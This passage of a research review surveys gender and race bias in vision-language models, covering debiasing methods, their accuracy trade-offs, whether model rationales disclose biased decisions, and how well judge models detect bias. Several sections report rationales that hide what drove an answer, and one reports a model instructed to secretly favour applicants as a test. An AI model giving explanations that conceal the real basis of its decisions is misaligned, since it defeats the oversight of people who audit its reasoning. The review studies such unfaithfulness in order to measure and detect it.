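| Prompt tuning | 14% / 2% / 15% | 0.24 | 762 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Pruning 10% | 54% / 40% / 33% | 0.38 | 1,474 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Pruning 50% | 42% / 28% / 31% | 0.05 | 864 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Full fine-tuning | 38% / 18% / 29% | 0.45 | 1,470 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
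| LoRA fine-tuning | 56% / 22% / 38% | 0.54 | 1,532 | 0.26 | 0.47 |

Prompt tuning nearly eliminated the models' measured bias but severely degraded their performance, an extreme case of over-debiasing. Girrbach and colleagues recommend fine-tuning as the best compromise, and LoRA for developers who want to keep more of the original performance.

The averages combine very different results from individual models. Fine-tuning removed almost all of InternVL2-8B's bias for skills and occupations, and halved its bias for traits. It increased bias in LLaVA-1.5-13B, which had been the least biased of the five models at the start.

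It is also unclear how many answers changed. Every method except the instructions uses the same loss:

|p(yes) − 0.5| + |p(no) − 0.5|

This trains the model to give "yes" and "no" similar probabilities, not to answer "unsure". If both probabilities move close to 0.5 for everyone, the difference between men and women shrinks even when the most likely answer stays the same. In one of Girrbach and colleagues' examples, LLaVA-1.6 answered "yes" when asked whether a man could use logical approaches. After fine-tuning, the three options had similar probabilities, but "yes" was still the most likely, so a user who sees only the chosen answer would notice no difference.

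In *Social Debiasing for Fair Multi-modal LLMs*, Cheng, Guo and colleagues measured chosen answers instead of probabilities. They generated about 60,000 pictures covering 18 social concepts, such as "good student", "belligerent" and "earning money", and showed people of different genders, races and ages for each concept. Ordinary fine-tuning treats every picture equally, while their method gives more attention to the combinations of concept and demographic group that the model neglects.

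The method multiplies the loss for each picture by e^(−skew). Skew compares a group's share of the people the model gives a certain label with the group's true share. Suppose half the nurses in the pictures are women, but women make up 75% of the people the model labels as nurses. The skew is ln(0.75/0.5) = 0.41 for women and ln(0.25/0.5) = −0.69 for men, so pictures of female nurses get a weight of 0.67 and pictures of male nurses get a weight of 2. The method also shows the model neglected combinations of group and label, such as male nurses, more often.

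The table gives MaxSkew on FairFace photographs, which Cheng and colleagues did not use for training, and accuracy on MMBench.

| Model | MaxSkew: original / ordinary fine-tuning / counter-stereotype training | MMBench: original / ordinary fine-tuning / counter-stereotype training |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 0.65 / 0.49 / 0.40 | 64.7% / 63.9% / 64.2% |
| LLaVA-13B | 0.59 / 0.41 / 0.38 | 67.7% / 67.3% / 68.3% |
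| Qwen-VL-7B | 0.85 / 0.69 / 0.26 | 74.1% / 74.8% / 75.6% |
| Bunny-8B | 0.53 / 0.42 / 0.26 | 76.5% / 76.4% / 76.3% |

In Qwen-VL, the most favoured group for a typical concept initially received the label 2.3 times as often as expected, and this fell to 1.3 times. Scores on MMBench and two other general tests fell by about half a percentage point at most. This is a much better trade-off than Girrbach and colleagues found, though the two studies define bias differently and tested only some of the same models.

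The variety of the pictures seems to matter as much as the loss function. Fine-tuning LLaVA-7B on the 18 concepts reduced bias by 64%, compared with 30% for an earlier set of 171,000 pictures that covers only occupations.

The test is rather artificial. The prompt instructs the model to judge the person "based on the race, gender, and age of the face" and to choose one of the listed concepts. This encourages stereotyping and doesn't allow the answer "I can't tell", which would usually be best. The results show that training can change forced choices, but not that the model has learned to detect when evidence is lacking.

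Cheng and colleagues also argue that debiasing methods for CLIP cannot be used on generative models, which learn to predict the next word instead of matching images with text. This is true of methods that need similarity scores, but not of an adversary that takes hidden states as input, as in FairLLaVA.

### Fairer answers or fewer answers

A model can improve its bias score by not mentioning gender. Zhao and colleagues are unusual in reporting both a bias score and coverage, the share of answers that name a gender. Their method, ViD, needs no training. It changes the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each word or image patch influences the others. With ViD, the text can still draw on the image but has less influence on how the model processes the image. This is meant to stop a stereotype about guards, for example, from overriding a clear picture of a female guard.

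Zhao and colleagues define the bias score inconsistently. Their formula gives 0 to a correct gender and 1 to a wrong one, but they treat scores near 1 as fair. The figures make sense if they are the share of correct labels among answers that name a gender. On that reading, multiplying the score by coverage gives the share of all photographs that LLaVA labelled correctly:

| Photographs | Bias score, before / after | Coverage, before / after | Correct share of all photographs, before / after |
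|---|---|---|---|
| FACET | 0.927 / 0.993 | 100% / 95.4% | 92.7% / 94.7% |
| COCO | 0.671 / 0.998 | 100% / 91.2% | 67.1% / 91.0% |
| FairFace | 0.966 / 0.980 | 100% / 95.4% | 96.6% / 93.4% |

The improvement on COCO holds even if every missing answer counts as a mistake. On FACET most of the gain disappears, and on FairFace the model does slightly worse than before.

The score can be misleading on its own. Zhao and colleagues tried five versions of the attention change on 5,000 FACET photographs. With the three highest-scoring versions, all above 0.998, the model named a gender for only 9.3%, 4.9% and 0.2% of the people. The version they chose had the lowest score, 0.991, but with it the model named a gender for 95.8%.

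LLaVA kept most of its general ability. Its score on MMMU, a test of university-level questions with images, fell from 32.4 to 31.8. Its accuracy on POPE rose from 82.6% to 83.1%, but the share of objects it found among those present fell from 82.3% to 75.8%.

A caption can reasonably leave out gender. "A person cutting vegetables" is a good caption, and Jung and colleagues count such wording as correct. Their method adjusts the probabilities of gendered words as the model generates text, either towards neutral wording or towards the gender that an image classifier detects. The neutral version reduced pronoun errors in Qwen2.5-VL from 2.1% to 0.01%, though a model could achieve the same result by always writing "the person".

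The version that keeps gender in the text made much less difference. In LLaVA, the gap in error rates between men and women fell from 3.1 to 2.9 points, a change well within the margin of error. LLaVA's accuracy on direct questions about gender stayed at 87.0%, so this version did not make the model less informative.

Bias can also fall because the model stops choosing the right answer. In Xiao and colleagues' test, the prompt that asks for an explanation of possible bias halved Qwen3-VL's bias but lowered its accuracy by eight points. For example, without the prompt, the model gave the correct occupation a probability of 94% for a picture of a legal secretary and 77% for the version with the other gender. With the prompt, these probabilities fell to 16% and 6%. The gap narrowed from 16 to 10 points, but the model now ranked "lawyer" above the correct answer for both pictures.

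### Is adversarial debiasing fragile?

There is very little direct evidence on whether adversarial debiasing is fragile in generative VLMs and often reduces their accuracy, as it is reputed to do in VLMs generally. The evidence consists mainly of the two tests of DeAR, a baseline in Bhosale and colleagues' experiments, and FairLLaVA itself if one counts it as adversarial. All of the negative results come from teams that were comparing an adversary with their own competing method.

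The strongest support for adversarial training's poor reputation comes from a baseline tested by Bhosale and colleagues. They trained a classifier to predict race, age and gender, froze it, and then trained the report-writing model to make the classifier's predictions fail. The overall GREEN score fell from 35.8 to 9.4. The gaps between groups also shrank, but mainly because the reports had become poor for every group.

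They blame the frozen classifier for making the model forget clinical knowledge, but their experiment on age suggests that freezing explains only a small part of the loss. In that experiment, the overall score was 33.1 with a frozen classifier and 34.1 with one trained alongside the model. The failed baseline also targeted three attributes at once and acted on three layers of the language model instead of one, and those choices may have contributed more to its collapse.

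In Zhao and colleagues' tests, DeAR seems to have failed in another way. In InstructBLIP, another generative VLM, it left coverage at 100% but reduced the score on FACET from 0.890 to 0.024. If the score is the share of correct labels, the model gave almost everyone the wrong gender, which would be the flipping problem again. This is uncertain because the score's definition is unclear.

There is reasonably good evidence that adversarial training is fragile. The same method left LLaVA almost unchanged when one team used it and ruined the model when another did, and small differences in setup seem to matter a great deal. Researchers also disagree on whether to freeze the adversary. Seth and colleagues froze it because joint training failed to converge on CLIP, while Bhosale and colleagues got better results from joint training.

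The claim about accuracy is weaker. FairLLaVA lost only 1.5 GREEN points on one X-ray dataset and gained slightly on the other, and in Jung and colleagues' tests, DeAR worsened the gender gap without much effect on overall performance. Counter-stereotype training has the better record on general-purpose assistants, but none of these studies compared it with a jointly trained adversary on the same model or tested such an adversary on questions like the disambiguated ones in BBQ-V.

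## Whether biased decisions show in the rationale

A judge model looks for bias in a rationale, so it is useful only to the extent that the rationale is faithful, meaning that it reflects what determined the answer. A few studies examine faithfulness with images, but the best evidence on decisions about people comes from text-only tests, even though many of the tested models also accept images.

### Turbans, dreadlocks and smiles

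Some VLM rationales are openly stereotyped. In Desai and colleagues' occupation study, Qwen-2.5-VL-3B labelled a person in a turban "Criminal" and linked the turban to gangs. LLaVA-1.5-7B labelled a man with dreadlocks "Musician", citing his hair and facial expression. A judge could flag both rationales, although the man's expression is a relevant cue, since he looks as if he might be singing.

Stereotypes are easier to see for some groups than others. Desai and colleagues often found terms such as "African American", "South Asian", "turban" and "hijab" in the rationales, but few comparable terms for other groups. Most rationales mentioned generic traits, such as a smile or a professional manner. A judge model that searches for demographic language would therefore miss much of the bias when the rationale doesn't name the person's group.

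Asking for a rationale can also change the decision. When the prompt requested one, the peak count for "Criminal", summed over the five models, fell from 8 to 5. The models also labelled fewer women "Business Owner", while the peak for "Social Worker" rose. These counts are too small to show that reasoning helps, and the predictions still leaned towards the same groups. But they are a reason for caution in an audit, because a model asked for a rationale may answer differently than it does in ordinary use.

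Desai and colleagues suspect that many of the rationales are justifications made up after the fact. Their evidence is a set of examples, such as the smile cited to support "Engineer" for a man and "Homemaker" for a woman. They did not alter the photographs to find out which features changed the answers.

### What VLM rationales leave out

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, did alter the inputs. They asked 12 VLMs which of two objects in a picture was closer to the camera, then added a cue that pointed to the right or the wrong answer. Some cues were in the text, such as a hint or an asterisk beside one option. Others were in the image, such as a written hint or a thicker box around one object. If a model answered correctly when the cue pointed to the right answer but not when it pointed to the wrong one, the cue had probably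 changed its answer. GPT-4.1 then classified each rationale by whether it relied on the cue, mentioned but discarded it, or didn't mention it.

Models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers, cited the cue much more often than the other models did. Ordinary models almost never cited it, however strongly it affected them, and neither did models trained to imitate written examples of reasoning.

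Even the reinforcement-learning models cited cues in the image less often than cues in the text, and they cited explicit hints more often than subtle markings. They hardly ever mentioned the thickness of a box or whether an object was on the left or right. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that rationales tend to include influences that seem reasonable, such as a hint, and omit those that would be hard to defend, though they have no theory that explains the pattern. If they are right, judges would have trouble detecting social bias from rationales, because a person's gender or race is seldom a defensible reason for a decision.

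One of their tests does involve gender. The models decided whether celebrities in the CelebA photographs had blond hair, which is more common among the women in that dataset. In a comparison task, the models classified birds as water birds or land birds, and the background sometimes suggested the wrong answer. The table shows accuracy when the gender or background fits the correct answer and when it does not, along with the share of rationales that cite gender or background as a reason.

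| Model | Hair colour: accuracy, fits / does not fit | Rationales citing gender | Birds: accuracy, fits / does not fit | Rationales citing background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 92% / 82% | 0% | 98% / 75% | 88% |
| Llama-3.2V-11B | 94% / 88% | 0% | 97% / 49% | 41% |
| QVQ-72B | 93% / 85% | 1% | 96% / 62% | 88% |
| o4-mini | 93% / 86% | 0% | 96% / 85% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% / 87% | 0% | 97% / 90% | 70% |

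Many of the hair-colour rationales mention the person's gender, but almost none give it as a reason. The last three models in the table were trained with reinforcement learning, which made rationales disclose hints more often but made no difference here.

This is the most direct evidence on gender in VLM rationales, but it is weaker than the evidence on planted cues. The two sets of hair-colour questions use different photographs, so something other than gender could explain part of the gap in accuracy. The gap is also fairly small, and if gender affected only a few answers, most of the rationales that didn't mention gender were accurate.

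Balasubramanian and colleagues also found what they call inconsistent reasoning, in which a rationale supports the correct answer and then abruptly gives the other one. In one example, the model wrote that a refrigerator looked smaller and more distant than a door, then concluded that the refrigerator was closer. A judge could detect such reversals without knowing their cause. They were more common when a cue pointed to the wrong answer, which makes them a useful warning sign, but they were less common with visual cues and rare in the hair-colour test.

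### Biased thoughts and biased answers in text models

Research on unfaithful rationales began with text-only models. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues planted cues in prompts, such as always listing the correct answer first in the worked examples before a question. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) credits them with the foundational demonstration that features of a prompt can systematically influence a model without appearing in its explanation. When Balasubramanian and colleagues repeated the answer-order test on newer text models, the rationales still rarely mentioned the cue, even in models trained to reason.

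Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, tested whether social bias in a model's answers also appears in its explanations. They ran BBQ on five small text-only models and collected an answer and an explanation for each question. For each of 11 kinds of bias, they calculated the correlation between bias in the answers and in the explanations. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two always occur together, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

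Every correlation was below 0.6. For age, nationality and socioeconomic status, they ranged from about 0.30 to 0.56 across the five models. For religion and sexual orientation, most were not significantly different from zero, although these categories had the fewest test questions (160 and 112).

Even with correlations of this size, a judge can detect some biased answers from their explanations. If 200 of 1,000 answers and 200 of their explanations are biased, and the correlation between the two is 0.5, then 120 of the biased answers come with a biased explanation. A judge that recognised every biased explanation would catch 60% of the biased answers, miss the other 80, and wrongly flag 80 unbiased ones.

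The actual relationship could be stronger or weaker than Rajwal and colleagues report, because their reference labels came from another model. Llama 3 70B labelled each explanation as biased or unbiased, given its context and question. Random labelling errors would lower the correlation, but if Llama tended to label an explanation biased whenever it supported a wrong answer, the correlation would be too high. Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *BiasTrace*, criticise the study for using unvalidated labels. Rajwal and colleagues also tested a smaller judge model, which scored 0.84 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, but this score measures agreement with Llama's labels rather than with human judgements.

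The answer labels have a different problem, because Rajwal and colleagues counted every wrong answer as biased, including "unknown" when the context made the answer clear. Such an overcautious answer would usually have a neutral explanation, which would weaken the correlation. The problem could be large, since Ramineni and colleagues found that, in the text models they tested, fewer than 5% of wrong answers to disambiguated questions followed the stereotype.

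Rajwal and colleagues' prompt listed the answer before the explanation, so the models probably wrote many of these "thoughts" after choosing an answer. The study is therefore better evidence about explanations than about reasoning that comes before an answer.

Written reasoning can still influence an answer. When Rajwal and colleagues inserted a model's own unbiased explanations into the prompt, its answers generally became fairer, and biased explanations made them less fair. But an explanation often reveals the answer it supports, so the models may simply have repeated that answer.

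### Attributes that change decisions but go unmentioned

Comparing labels for thoughts and answers cannot show what caused a decision. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, changed one attribute of an application at a time and looked for attributes that altered the decision without appearing among the stated reasons. They tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. Most of these models also accept images, but the applications contained only text. The procedure is largely automatic:

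1. A language model reads 30 applications and suggests attributes that might affect the decision. It does not see the tested model's answers.
2. For each attribute, a language model writes two versions of each application, such as one with the name "Neil" and one with "Neila".
3. The tested model decides on both versions and explains each decision.
4. A judge model reads the rationales for the pairs in which the decision changed. If more than 30% cite the attribute as a reason, the researchers drop it, because the influence is not hidden.
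5. A statistical test checks whether the changes favour one version more often than chance would explain.

Suppose the researchers test names on 1,336 résumés. In 90 cases, the model offers an interview only to the version with a Black-sounding name, and in 40 cases only to the version with a white-sounding name. The effect is (90 − 40)/1,336, or 3.7 percentage points. The test, called McNemar's test, uses only the pairs in which the decision changed:

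(90 − 40)² / (90 + 40) = 19.2

If names made no difference, this value would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. Arcuschin and colleagues set a stricter threshold because they tested many attributes.

The table shows their hiring results in percentage points. All the effects favour women and Black candidates. A range covers different ways of signalling the same attribute, and "often cited" means the rationales mentioned the attribute too often for it to count as hidden.

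| Model | Effect in favour of women | Effect in favour of Black candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Often cited | 3.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.0 | Often cited |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.9 | Often cited |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.8–3.0 | 2.8–3.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Often cited | 2.7–3.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 3.1–3.7 | 3.5–5.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–5.1 | 3.0–3.7 |

A bias of 3 to 5 points is small for any one applicant but could affect thousands of people if many employers use the same model. A judge model instructed to check for prejudice against women or Black people would also be checking for the opposite of this bias.

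Hidden biases do sometimes appear in the rationale. In the loan test, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often. In one pair of applications, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Across the pairs in which the decision changed, 12.4% of responses cited religion. A judge reading every rationale might notice those cases but would miss most of the changed decisions.

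The method seems reasonably reliable. Arcuschin and colleagues instructed one model to secretly favour certain applicants in 40 test cases, and the method detected the bias in 34. It is less certain that each edit changed only the intended attribute. A quality check removed 42% of the suggested attributes for problems like this, and some faulty edits probably remain. About a third of the reported biases also have 95% confidence intervals that include zero. The findings for gender and race are more convincing than the rest because they recur across models and tasks.

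Arcuschin and colleagues also compared QwQ-32B, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, with a similar model that did not. On loan applications, the two models had the same number of hidden biases, and the researchers filtered out nearly the same share of attributes based on each model's rationales. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made VLM rationales more open about planted hints and markings, but not about the influence of gender. Both studies suggest that a model can become more open about hints without becoming more open about social bias.

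### Two résumés, two clean rationales

Arcuschin and colleagues took their résumés from *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025). That study also used only text and found larger effects, which Arcuschin and colleagues put at 6 to 12 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks varied the names and pronouns on each résumé and told the models not to discriminate. Bias was close to zero in a simple test, but it returned when they added a real company's description of its culture or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The biases again favoured Black and female candidates.

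Arcuschin and colleagues attribute their smaller effects partly to reasoning, which can reduce bias. In one of Karvonen and Marks's tests, three leading models showed a racial bias of 6 to 9 points when they answered only "yes" or "no", and no measurable bias when they had to explain their answers. But the bias returned under the stricter hiring instruction, even with explanations. Claude 4 Sonnet favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points while using its built-in reasoning, so reasoning cannot explain the whole difference between the studies. Arcuschin and colleagues also call their figures lower bounds because their statistical tests are deliberately strict.

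One pair of responses from Claude 4 Sonnet illustrates what a judge model would have to evaluate. The prompt described an IT job at Meta with more than 200 applicants and 20 interview places. The two résumés were identical except for the name, the pronouns and the matching email address.

| | Tamika Williams (she/her) | Todd Baker (he/him) |
|---|---|---|
| Strengths in the rationale | About 20 years in IT, engineering degree, leadership, military background | More than 20 years in IT, engineering degree, leadership, military background |
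| Concerns in the rationale | Government background, résumé format, older technology | Government background, résumé format, no mention of modern technology, no location |
| Weighing | Her skills are transferable and her experience outweighs the concerns | His format and lack of technology-company experience may keep him out of the top tier |
| Decision | Interview | Reject |

Each rationale is plausible on its own. Neither gives race or gender as a reason, and a hiring manager could defend either decision. A judge model given only Baker's rationale could not detect the bias, however capable it was, because the text contains only a strict but reasonable assessment.

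The bias becomes visible only when someone compares the outcomes for paired résumés. A single pair doesn't prove bias, because a model can give different answers to the same borderline résumé by chance. The evidence comes from many pairs, in which decisions changed in favour of Black and female candidates more often than against them. A judge model given both rationales could detect that the same facts led to opposite conclusions, but someone would first have to create the second résumé.

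Karvonen and Marks checked the rationales for all 63 résumés where changing the name and pronouns changed Claude's decision. None acknowledged race or gender as a factor. With a sample of 63, the true rate of acknowledgment could be as high as about 5%. For other models with biased outcomes, a keyword search and a review by GPT-4o also found no rationale that mentioned race or gender.

An experiment on the models' internal vectors also suggests that demographic information influenced the decisions. Karvonen and Marks identified directions in these vectors that correspond to race and gender, and moved each vector to a neutral midpoint along those directions. In four open-source models, this reduced the bias to below 2.5 points, usually below 1. It also worked when the résumés had no names but mentioned an affiliation with a historically Black college. The models evidently used information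 that their rationales left out, and deleting names from the résumés would not have removed it.

VLM researchers can make similar comparisons with pictures. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) describes 480 images made from real photographs by editing only the facial features related to race and gender, leaving the clothes and background unchanged. Five VLMs still treated the groups differently in tasks that included recommending a salary, and the size of the differences varied considerably with the task. Because this test compares outcomes, it can reveal bias even when a model gives no rationale.

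### When the bias is in the text

Rationales are more informative when a model's reasoning leads it to a biased answer. *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025) gives an example from a text model. The reasoning first reaches the correct answer, "unknown", then adds irrelevant details, repeats a stereotype over several sentences and ends with the stereotyped answer. A judge could flag this text and might even identify where the reasoning went wrong.

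A rationale can contain warning signs of bias even without offensive language. Ramineni and colleagues found that the behaviour that best predicted biased answers in two text-only reasoning models was overthinking, in which a model repeatedly expresses self-doubt or returns to the same options.

Models differ widely in how often their rationales mention demographic attributes. Grok 4.1 Fast's rationales mentioned one attribute related to race in 67.5% of ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In university admissions, Grok's rationales sometimes cited an applicant's background as an advantage because it "adds diversity value", which a judge would easily detect. In loan decisions, however, they noted demographic details and described them as irrelevant. A judge cannot tell from the rationale alone whether that is true.

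Karvonen and Marks suggest that a model's written reasoning may reflect its decision process fairly well when the task is hard enough to require several steps. Screening a résumé does not require step-by-step reasoning, because many explanations can justify either decision. If Karvonen and Marks are right, judges should work better on problems that require such reasoning than on quick impressions of a face or an applicant.

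Reading a model's reasoning may also become less useful. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor an AI agent's reasoning and actions are weakening.

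## How reliable judge models are at detecting bias

A judge model can miss bias even when it appears in a rationale. Most bias judges are general-purpose models that follow a written rubric, and few studies report how often their judge agrees with people.

### How a bias judge works

El Kady and colleagues published the full prompt for the judge in their compression study, in which GPT-5.4-mini scored rationales written by three generative VLMs. For each rationale, the judge receives:

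- the question and its context
- the answer options and the model's choice
- the rationale itself
- the demographic groups relevant to the question

The judge does not receive the correct answer and is instructed not to assess whether the model chose correctly. The prompt doesn't list a picture among the inputs, although the study also covers BBQ-V, whose questions are about photographs. If a rationale cites a nurse's uniform, a judge without the picture cannot check whether the person is wearing one.

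According to the prompt, mentioning a group is not evidence of bias on its own. This matters for BBQ, where a good rationale often has to name both groups, as in "the text doesn't say whether the girl or the boy is bad at maths". The judge checks for unjustified stereotypes, assumptions, preferences or differences in treatment, and scores the rationale from 1 to 100. A score of 1 means no discernible bias, 21 to 40 means mild assumptions with limited influence on the reasoning, and 81 to 100 means strong bias that drives the reasoning. A rationale that only repeats the answer, or refuses without explaining why, gets no score.

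El Kady and colleagues define the bias score as the average of these scores and the prevalence of bias as the share of scored rationales above 1. If seven of ten rationales score 1, one scores 15, one scores 60 and one gets no score, the average is 82/9, or 9.1, and the prevalence is 2/9, or 22%. One rationale scoring 74 and eight scoring 1 would give the same average but a prevalence of only 11%, so the average alone cannot distinguish frequent mild bias from rare severe bias.

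### A better bias score from a worse model

As the first section described, compressing Gemma-4-12B lowered its accuracy on BBQ's text questions by seven points but improved its bias score from 2.84 to 2.24. The lowest possible score is 1, so the judge measured about a third less bias.

Accuracy on disambiguated questions, where the text makes the answer clear, fell by 14.4 points, and the prevalence of bias fell by 3.3 points. On ambiguous questions, both figures changed by less than half a point. The apparent gain in fairness therefore came from questions the model had become worse at answering.

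One likely reason is that the compressed model answered "unknown" more often when it should have named a person, and a rationale for "unknown" contains little for a judge to flag. Another possibility is that the judge had wrongly flagged some correct answers because they fit a stereotype, and such cases became less common. El Kady and colleagues do not report which wrong answers the model chose, so the cause is uncertain.

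The judge's second score, for reasoning quality, fell only from 91.75 to 90.06, so it would have given little warning. Its rubric also excludes whether the answer is correct.

Compression instead raised the bias scores of the other two models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 4.5 points of accuracy and its bias score rose from 5.64 to 6.69, while Qwen3-VL-30B lost 4.2 points and its score rose from 6.50 to 7.34. Both lost accuracy mainly on ambiguous questions. A judged bias score can therefore rise or fall as a model gets worse, so developers need to report it alongside accuracy on both ambiguous and unambiguous questions.

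### Judges on image tasks

*FairLens* asks eight generative VLMs 31 open-ended questions about each of 1,505 photographs of faces, in settings related to hiring, the law and healthcare. This produces 46,655 free-text answers per model. The judge is DeepEval's BiasMetric, a ready-made tool that uses a language model to extract the opinions in an answer and flag those that show bias. The bias rate is the share of answers it flags.

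The models also answer 38 multiple-choice questions. An answer is sound if it follows the evidence in the question, or if it is "cannot tell" when the question can't be answered from a face.

| Model | Sound multiple-choice answers | Free-text answers flagged as biased |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 77.1% | 1.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 85.7% | 7.8% |
| InternVL3 | 88.1% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 65.8% | 11.2% |
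| Ovis2.5 | 93.8% | 12.2% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 21.9% | 14.6% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 35.0% | 19.5% |
| CogVLM | 62.3% | 21.9% |

Multiple-choice results and the judge's bias rates sometimes conflict sharply. On healthcare questions, only 4.4% of Llama-3.2-Vision's multiple-choice answers were sound, because it almost always inferred illness, pain or a professional role from a face, while 86.7% of InternVL3's were sound. But the judge flagged 10.6% of InternVL3's free-text answers as biased and 7.1% of Llama's. The questions differ, so both sets of results could be accurate, but anyone choosing a model for a hospital from the bias rates alone would wrongly pick Llama.

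Some of the questions also make the bias rate hard to interpret. One asks what in a person's appearance "could lead to a mistaken impression of aggression or criminal intent". To answer, a model has to describe a stereotype, even if it rejects it, and a judge may flag the description. Such questions cannot explain all the flags, because the rate was highest for hiring, which has fewer of them.

The judge flagged more answers about men than about women (18.6% versus 15.1% for hiring), and more about older people than about younger people. The VLMs may write more biased text about men and older people, or the judge may be more sensitive to bias against them. *FairLens* reports neither a comparison with human labels nor confidence intervals, so its results cannot distinguish these explanations.

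A judge that receives the picture could in principle do better. In *Bias in the Picture*, Narayanan, Khazaie and Raza (2025) gave GPT-4o the image, the question, and the answer and rationale from each of 15 generative VLMs. The test used 1,343 pairs, each made up of a news photograph and a question. The judge scored bias from 0 to 100, and separately scored accuracy and how well the answer matched the image.

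Bias scores ranged from 9.5 for Qwen2.5-VL to 19.6 for PaliGemma. Phi-4's answers matched the images best, with a score of 81.7, but its bias score of 17.1 was among the highest. A model's answers can evidently match an image well and still add assumptions about the people in it. The average bias score across the 15 models was about 21 for questions about occupation, 18 for gender and 9 for race.

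These numbers are difficult to interpret because the rubric defines the score in two ways. Its formula calculates the percentage of the answer's subjective opinions that are biased, but its scoring guide is based on severity, with 10 to 29 for slight and probably unintentional bias and 80 to 100 for openly discriminatory content. If one of an answer's two opinions is slightly biased, the score is 50 under the formula but 10 to 29 under the guide.

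Narayanan and colleagues say that people partly validated the judge but do not report how often the judge and those people agreed. The low score for race could mean that the models showed less racial bias or that GPT-4o was worse at detecting it.

### Agreement with people

*ViLBias* (Raza, Saleh and colleagues, 2024) reports how closely VLMs agreed with expert reviewers when judging pictures and text, but for slanted news coverage rather than demographic bias. Three VLMs each labelled 40,945 news items as biased or unbiased, three times per item. A majority vote decided each model's label, and a second vote combined the labels from the three models. Agreement with expert reviewers reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.72, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

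The models labelled 56% of the items as biased. If the experts found bias about as often, a kappa of 0.72 means that the experts and models agreed on roughly 86% of items. This probably overstates how often they would agree independently, because the experts could see the labels they were assessing, and Raza and colleagues had adjusted the prompts in response to earlier reviews.

The largest test of a bias judge on real use comes from a text-only study, OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024). It examined first-person fairness, which is whether a chatbot treats its own users differently, in this case based on their names. ChatGPT answered the same request for users with different names, such as John and Amanda. GPT-4o then compared the two answers, without knowing which name went with which answer, and assessed whether the difference reflected a harmful stereotype. OpenAI used GPT-4o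 to analyse patterns across millions of real requests so that researchers did not have to read private conversations.

Comparing two answers avoids one of the main weaknesses of bias judges, which is that a difference in treatment may not be visible in either answer alone. The judge found harmful stereotypes in about 0.1% of cases overall, and in up to about 1% in some domains for older models. Rates were higher for longer, open-ended tasks and highest for "Write a story". Stories for users with female-sounding names more often had female protagonists, which some users might welcome.

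OpenAI asked people to rate a set of public chats and compared their ratings with those of GPT-4o, the judge model. For gender, the two agreed more than 90% of the time. Agreement was lower for race and ethnicity, and OpenAI acknowledges that the judge needs to be more accurate. The judge also found fewer harmful stereotypes about race than about gender, but part of this difference may be due to cases it missed, since it agreed less with people about race.

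Even 90% agreement is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the chats contained stereotypes. If people found stereotypes in 5% of the chats, a judge that never flagged anything would agree with them 95% of the time. OpenAI has nevertheless made the method part of its standard model evaluations and says it will inform decisions about releasing future systems.

There are also figures for how often two judges of text-only reasoning, covered in the next section, agree with people. But neither *FairLens* nor Narayanan and colleagues report how often their judge agrees with people about demographic bias in answers to questions about images.

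### Judges that barely use the picture

A judge model may not use the image it is given. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) had VLMs choose the better of two answers to a question about an image, both with and without the image, and compared the choices with human preferences. Guessing would match those preferences 50% of the time. On one of their two benchmarks, GPT-4o agreed with people 66.5% of the time with the image and 65.5% without it. For Gemini-2.5-Flash, the figures were 66.9% and 64.9%, and two versions of LLaVA did slightly better without the image.

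Narayanan and colleagues used GPT-4o as their judge. Scoring one answer for bias differs from choosing between two, but the result is still a reason to doubt that their judge checked rationales against the photographs.

The judges tended to prefer the answer with more detail or explanation instead of checking the image. In one example, a judge compared two answers to a question about the name of a park. It chose an invented name, supposedly carved on a bench, over the correct answer that the name wasn't visible in the image. Yet the same model answered correctly when asked the question directly.

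Zou and colleagues measure this preference by comparing how often a judge agrees with people who prefer the more informative answer and with people who prefer the less informative one, usually because the other is wrong. GPT-4o agreed 85.3% of the time in the first case and 26.3% in the second. The difference of 59 percentage points is its informativeness bias. This bias was above 30 points for Gemini-2.5-Flash and above 50 for the other models in the main comparison, although Phi-4-multimodal was less affected.

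GPT-4o's overall accuracy understates the problem because people preferred the less informative answer in only 32% of the benchmark's cases. GPT-4o was right in 26.3% of those cases and 85.3% of the rest, or about 66% overall. With equal numbers of both kinds, its accuracy would be about 56%.

Length explains only part of the preference. When the two answers were about equally long, GPT-4o's informativeness bias was still 44.6 points.

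None of these experiments concern demographic bias, but the same problem could easily affect judgments of it. The correct answer to an ambiguous BBQ-V question is "unknown", which is short and uninformative, while a stereotyped answer names a person and gives reasons. A judge with the same preference would tend to reward the stereotyped answer, especially if its rubric also includes helpfulness or detail.

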